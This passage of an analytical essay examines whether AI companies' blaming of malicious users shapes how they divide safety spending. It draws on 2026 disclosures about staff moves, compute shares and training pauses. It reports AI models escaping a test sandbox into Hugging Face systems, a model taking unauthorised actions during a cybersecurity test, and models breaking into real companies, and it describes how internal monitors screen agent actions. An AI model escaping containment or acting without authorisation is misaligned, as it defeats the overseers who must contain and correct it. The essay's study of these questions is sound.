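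The neglect seems to extend to everyday harm whether or not the user is malicious. Strauss and colleagues blame it on commercial incentives and on a philosophy that gives priority to unlikely catastrophes. In that philosophy, they write, the model itself is the source of risk because it might act on its own, which is nearly the reverse of bad-actor framing. If they are right, fear of models acting on their own, rather than fear of malicious users, has crowded out attention to ordinary harms. They support this claim with a short history of the idea but do not test it.

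### Why papers are a poor guide to spending

A company might employ 200 people to catch fraudsters and publish nothing about their methods, while its five interpretability researchers publish six papers. Counting papers would then badly misrepresent how the company spends its money.

Delaney and colleagues give several reasons why companies keep safety research to themselves. Competitors could use some of it to make their own models more capable, there may be national security concerns, and writing a paper is a lot of work. They also note that secrecy varies by subject, since interpretability research is relatively unproblematic to publish, but attackers may learn from a paper on resisting attacks how to defeat the defence. Paper counts therefore probably understate work on malicious users in particular, which weakens the case against the hypothesis.

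The choice of documents also matters. Strauss and colleagues included research posts from Anthropic's and OpenAI's websites but excluded system cards, where both companies describe many of their tests with attackers.

*How Much of AI Labs' Research Is Safety?* tried to answer that question from public sources and ran into the same difficulty. One commenter replied that the important figure is safety's share of the work on frontier language models, and that the companies publish little of that work. The commenter added that Google DeepMind's safety share looks smaller than it otherwise would because the company freely publishes its scientific research on other subjects.

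### Staff and computing in 2026

In 2026 the companies began to disclose more direct evidence. Anthropic estimated that safety work used about 6% of its research and development computing in one week of July, according to EconoTimes' *Anthropic Estimated Safety Work Used 6% of AI Research Compute in July*. The estimate does not show how much of that 6% went to work on misuse.

IT之家's *Anthropic：Claude已主导26%内部AI研发工作* (2026), a Chinese news report, includes Anthropic's caveat that safety research usually needs much less computing than training a frontier model, so its share of computing does not measure total effort. A team of 50 people who read and discuss transcripts would add very little to that share.

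The same disclosure describes how Anthropic monitors AI agents on its own systems. One monitor checks actions before they happen. In August it blocked over 20,000 of more than a billion decisions, or about 0.002%. Another monitor reviews finished work and flags about 100,000 transcripts a week for a closer look, of which about 50 reach a human reviewer. These methods resemble abuse detection, but the company is using them on its own models.

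In August 2026, OpenAI announced a monitoring system for its riskiest internal work. *OpenAI’s safety monitoring adds about 20% compute overhead* (Constantin, 2026) reports that the system adds about 20% to the computing used for the work it covers, and that OpenAI will not charge customers for it. If that work had cost $100 million in computing, monitoring it would cost about another $20 million, which a company would not spend if it thought only its customers were dangerous.

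Anthropic's announcement of 30 November 2026 is the clearest evidence about staff. *Anthropic hits pause on the release of its next AI model* (Nolan, 2026) reports that when the company delayed pretraining its next model from November to January, it had in recent months moved dozens of technical staff to alignment, security, monitoring and safeguards, and was now moving more than 100 others, including several senior leaders. Most of those moved earlier came from the teams that train Anthropic's models and run them for users.

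Only some of this spending addresses model failure. Alignment work clearly does, but safeguards are mostly meant to stop malicious users, and monitoring can catch misbehavior by either a user or a model. Better security protects the model's weights from thieves, who are malicious but need not be users. Anthropic did not say how many people went to each area, so the total shows that safety work grew, but not which kind grew most.

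It is also unclear how far the delay set Anthropic back. Amodei called six weeks "very substantial" in a race where the leading American companies are rarely more than a few months apart. But Rojas (2026), in *Anthropic delays next frontier Claude model pretraining to January*, points to a footnote in which Amodei says that smaller-scale research continues and will make up some, though far from all, of the lost time. A commenter on StanislavKrym's post wondered whether the company had finished one round of pretraining and would now use its computers for later stages of training, as it might have done anyway. Another thought that a fake pause would probably prompt a whistleblower to come forward. The staff moves are harder to explain as routine, since a natural gap between training runs is no reason to reassign senior leaders indefinitely.

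### Does the stated cause decide the spending?

The best evidence that blaming malicious users steers investment is still OpenAI's admission that, when it released the sycophantic update to GPT-4o, the tests that could block a release focused mostly on malicious users. The hypothesis predicts this focus, but OpenAI did not say why it had set up its tests that way.

The incidents of summer 2026 are a useful comparison because the companies had no malicious user to blame. In July, OpenAI models being tested for hacking skills escaped their sandbox, the closed environment meant to contain them, and got into the systems of Hugging Face, a software-hosting company. OpenAI stopped one kind of training on its newest models for two weeks, kept its largest planned training run on hold and introduced the new monitoring. Nolan (2026) reported in September that Anthropic had also paused training of unreleased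 models for several weeks after two incidents involving its own models.

So when the model caused the problem, the companies invested in dealing with it. But because the stated cause was also the real one, it is impossible to tell whether the explanation or the event itself led to the investment. OpenAI may also have paused partly because of what people could do with its unreleased model, Astra. According to Constantin, tests on 7 August left the company unable to rule out that Astra had reached the "critical" level of cyber risk in its own safety framework.

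Other cases count against the premise that blaming malicious users steers investment. Meta blamed criminals for scam advertisements and still limited how much revenue its staff could sacrifice to stop them. OpenAI started adding parental controls to ChatGPT about two months before its lawyers blamed Adam Raine's death on misuse, so that legal argument cannot have prompted the controls. Strauss and colleagues saw no proportionate research investment by Anthropic in safeguards for released products, although the company had documented recruitment scams, malware and networks of political bots that used Claude. They were judging from published work, so they may have missed a good deal. Even so, if blaming malicious users does not reliably bring in money to fight them, it is unlikely to strongly influence the rest of the budget.

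### Where the money would otherwise go

The third premise assumes that work on malicious users and work on other harms compete for the same money. They may compete inside a safety team with a fixed budget, but the company as a whole can draw on much more money.

The economist Li Gan's *Safety Research and the Allocation of Frontier Compute* (2026) models a company that divides its computing between customers, safety research and research that makes models more capable. More safety research means taking computing from customers or from capability research, and the better source depends on how much customers would gain from reaching the most capable models sooner. The model is theoretical and treats safety research as a single activity, so it cannot show how a company would divide computing among different kinds of safety research. But it does identify customers and capability research, rather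 than stopping misuse, as the main competitors for that computing.

Anthropic's 6% illustrates the same point. Suppose half of that computing went to research on malicious users and half to research on model failure. The company could double the computing for model failure by ending all its research on misuse, or by cutting everything else from 94% of the total to 91%. The staff moves in November were of the second kind, since the people came mainly from teams that build and run models.

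Skilled people and computers are probably scarcer than money at Anthropic, so money may not be what limits its safety work. Mowshowitz puts the company's cash on hand at $131 billion and says it will need more computing than the roughly $800 billion worth it has already committed to. A fraud investigator cannot easily become an interpretability researcher, so dismissing all the fraud investigators would save some money but would not give Anthropic more people who could work out why a model deceives its testers.

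The premise is more convincing when it concerns time and attention. When testing before a release is as hurried as GPT-4o's reportedly was, the time staff spend on jailbreaks leaves less for checking for flattery. Senior managers' time is also limited. If blaming malicious users crowds out other work, it is more likely to do so by taking up this time than by changing the annual budget.

Structural harms would probably benefit least from any money that became available. None of the four areas Anthropic moved its staff to covers entry-level jobs or loss of trust in what people read. The delay itself may help a little by giving rivals slightly less reason to hurry, but it will not do much if they carry on as before.

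### Other explanations

Even where a company does spend heavily on stopping malicious users, bad-actor framing is only one possible reason. The simplest alternative is the severity of the harm. The spying and extortion campaigns that companies have uncovered were serious, and a biological weapon would be far worse. A company that ranked harms by the damage they could do would invest in weapons classifiers and in preventing a loss of control, and spend less on preventing bad tax advice. Anthropic and Google DeepMind appear to do roughly this. Severity doesn't explain as well why so few company papers dealt with medicine, where mistakes can kill people.

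**Tractability**, or how easy a problem is to make progress on, also helps explain the pattern. A program can check whether an attack worked, and closing an account takes moments. But companies also publish a lot on interpretability, which is hard. They may be more willing to take on a hard problem when the answer would improve the product. Delaney and colleagues call this incentive usefulness. Their example is human feedback, which researchers first developed as a safety technique but which also made chatbots more helpful. Usefulness would also explain the many papers on accuracy.

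Liability can give a company reasons both to avoid public research on honest users and to fix its product. Strauss and colleagues argue that a company's detailed records may contain evidence of bias or manipulation that it would rather not disclose. Eight state attorneys general sued OpenAI in October 2026 over harm to minors, and Hashim and Irwin (2026), in *Leading the Future stumbles as pro-safety PACs gain ground*, say that the suit follows the template of New Mexico's case against Meta. A company facing such a suit might sensibly improve its product quietly while its lawyers blame the user in court. An outsider who saw the company blame bad actors and publish little research on ordinary users could then conclude that one had caused the other, when the fear of lawsuits had caused both.

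**Reputation** matters because, as Delaney and colleagues point out, a company known for safety attracts staff and customers more easily. Amodei says many people joined Anthropic because of some responsible practice, and that once a few of them tell the companies they turned down, those companies nearly always become more interested in the practice. An interviewee in the study of social-impact tests described similar business motives for running the tests.

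The November delay fits this explanation quite well. Earlier that month, Nolan reports, more than 100 protesters gathered outside Anthropic's San Francisco headquarters to demand a ban on using AI models to build more capable successors, and a coalition declared that Anthropic was not a safe AI lab. Shares in the newly listed company rose by about 7% when the market opened after the announcement, which is weak evidence that investors did not punish the delay. The protesters were worried about the models themselves, so in this case concern for reputation would have moved money towards work on model failure.

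**Government demand** may favour work on malicious users. In February 2025 the British government renamed its AI Safety Institute the AI Security Institute. It said the institute would concentrate on serious risks with security implications, such as weapons, cyberattacks and crime, and would not focus on bias or freedom of speech. A company that wants to cooperate with the institute has a reason to prepare for those security risks first.

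But the new name cannot explain earlier concern about misuse. OpenAI was worrying about malicious applications of GPT-2 in 2019, more than four years before the institute opened. The change also hasn't confined the institute's work to malicious users. During one of its cybersecurity tests, which examined what a hacker might do with Claude Mythos 5, the model took actions that nobody had authorised, revealing a fault in the model itself. This was one of the two incidents that led Anthropic to pause training.

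The United States has shown similar interests. Its Super Intelligence Force, a government task force, first met in October 2026 and commissioned a report on AI risks in cybersecurity, biosecurity and model control, according to Hashim and Irwin. The first two mainly concern malicious people, while model control concerns the AI itself. Governments may influence companies' priorities, but they may also have taken their own priorities from the companies, whose threat reports and warnings they read.

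Insiders often mention competition first. Mills (2026), in *The trillion-dollar AI safety paradox*, reports that some of them think the race between companies and countries may be impossible to reconcile with safety. That would help explain why safety gets a small share of a company's resources, but it would explain much less about how the company divides that share between work on malicious users and work on faulty models.

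### Evidence that would separate them

These explanations lead to different predictions about what happens when a kind of harm stays the same but the company stops blaming users for it and admits that its model is at fault.

| Main influence on spending | What should happen to spending on the model |
|---|---|
| Bad-actor framing | It rises soon after the company changes its account |
| Severity | It stays the same until the company revises its estimate of the damage |
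| Tractability | It stays the same until someone finds a better test or repair |
| Liability | It follows lawsuits and rulings, whatever the company says in public |
| Reputation | It follows press coverage and favours measures that people can see |
| Government demand | It follows new rules, contracts and official tests |

A researcher would want to compare that company with another that had the same problem but kept blaming users. In an invented example, both companies start with ten people working on how their chatbots respond to users in distress. One admits that its model is at fault, and a year later it has 25 people on the problem. The other still blames users and has 18. Both teams grew, perhaps because of the same lawsuits, so admitting fault can explain at most the difference between the two increases, which is 15 − 8 = 7 people.

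Even those seven might have another cause. The first company may have decided to hire them before changing its story, and changed it to justify the expense. To rule this out, the researcher would need to know when managers approved the posts as well as when the company made its public statement.

Anthropic came fairly close to providing such a test in 2026. In September it revised its account of its models' break-ins at real companies to put some of the blame on the models, and over roughly the same period it moved staff to alignment and security. But StanislavKrym quotes Amodei as saying that no safety or security incident had prompted the November delay. Also, neither of Anthropic's accounts blamed a malicious user, so the episode could show at most that a company's explanation of a harm affects its spending. The dates of the staff moves are too vague to establish even this broader claim.

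Better records would help test whether blaming malicious users steers investment. In *Measurements for understanding the pace of AI development inside frontier labs*, Anthropic promises that outside evaluators will monitor figures such as its allocation of computing. Dean and Larsen (2026), in *Pacing AI via Compute Reallocation*, go further and propose that each company log all its computing in a database, with details such as who ran each job and why, and publish totals by category. They designed this to verify a slowdown in AI development, and their example has a single category for monitoring. To test the claim about blame, a company would have to separate the monitoring of customers from the monitoring of its own models, and report staff hours as well as computing.

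Court cases may produce some of this evidence sooner. Lawyers for the families suing OpenAI can ask for internal documents about what the company tested and when it approved the work. Reuters used similar documents to show that Meta had capped the cost of fighting scams, a limit Meta had not disclosed in its public statements about criminals.
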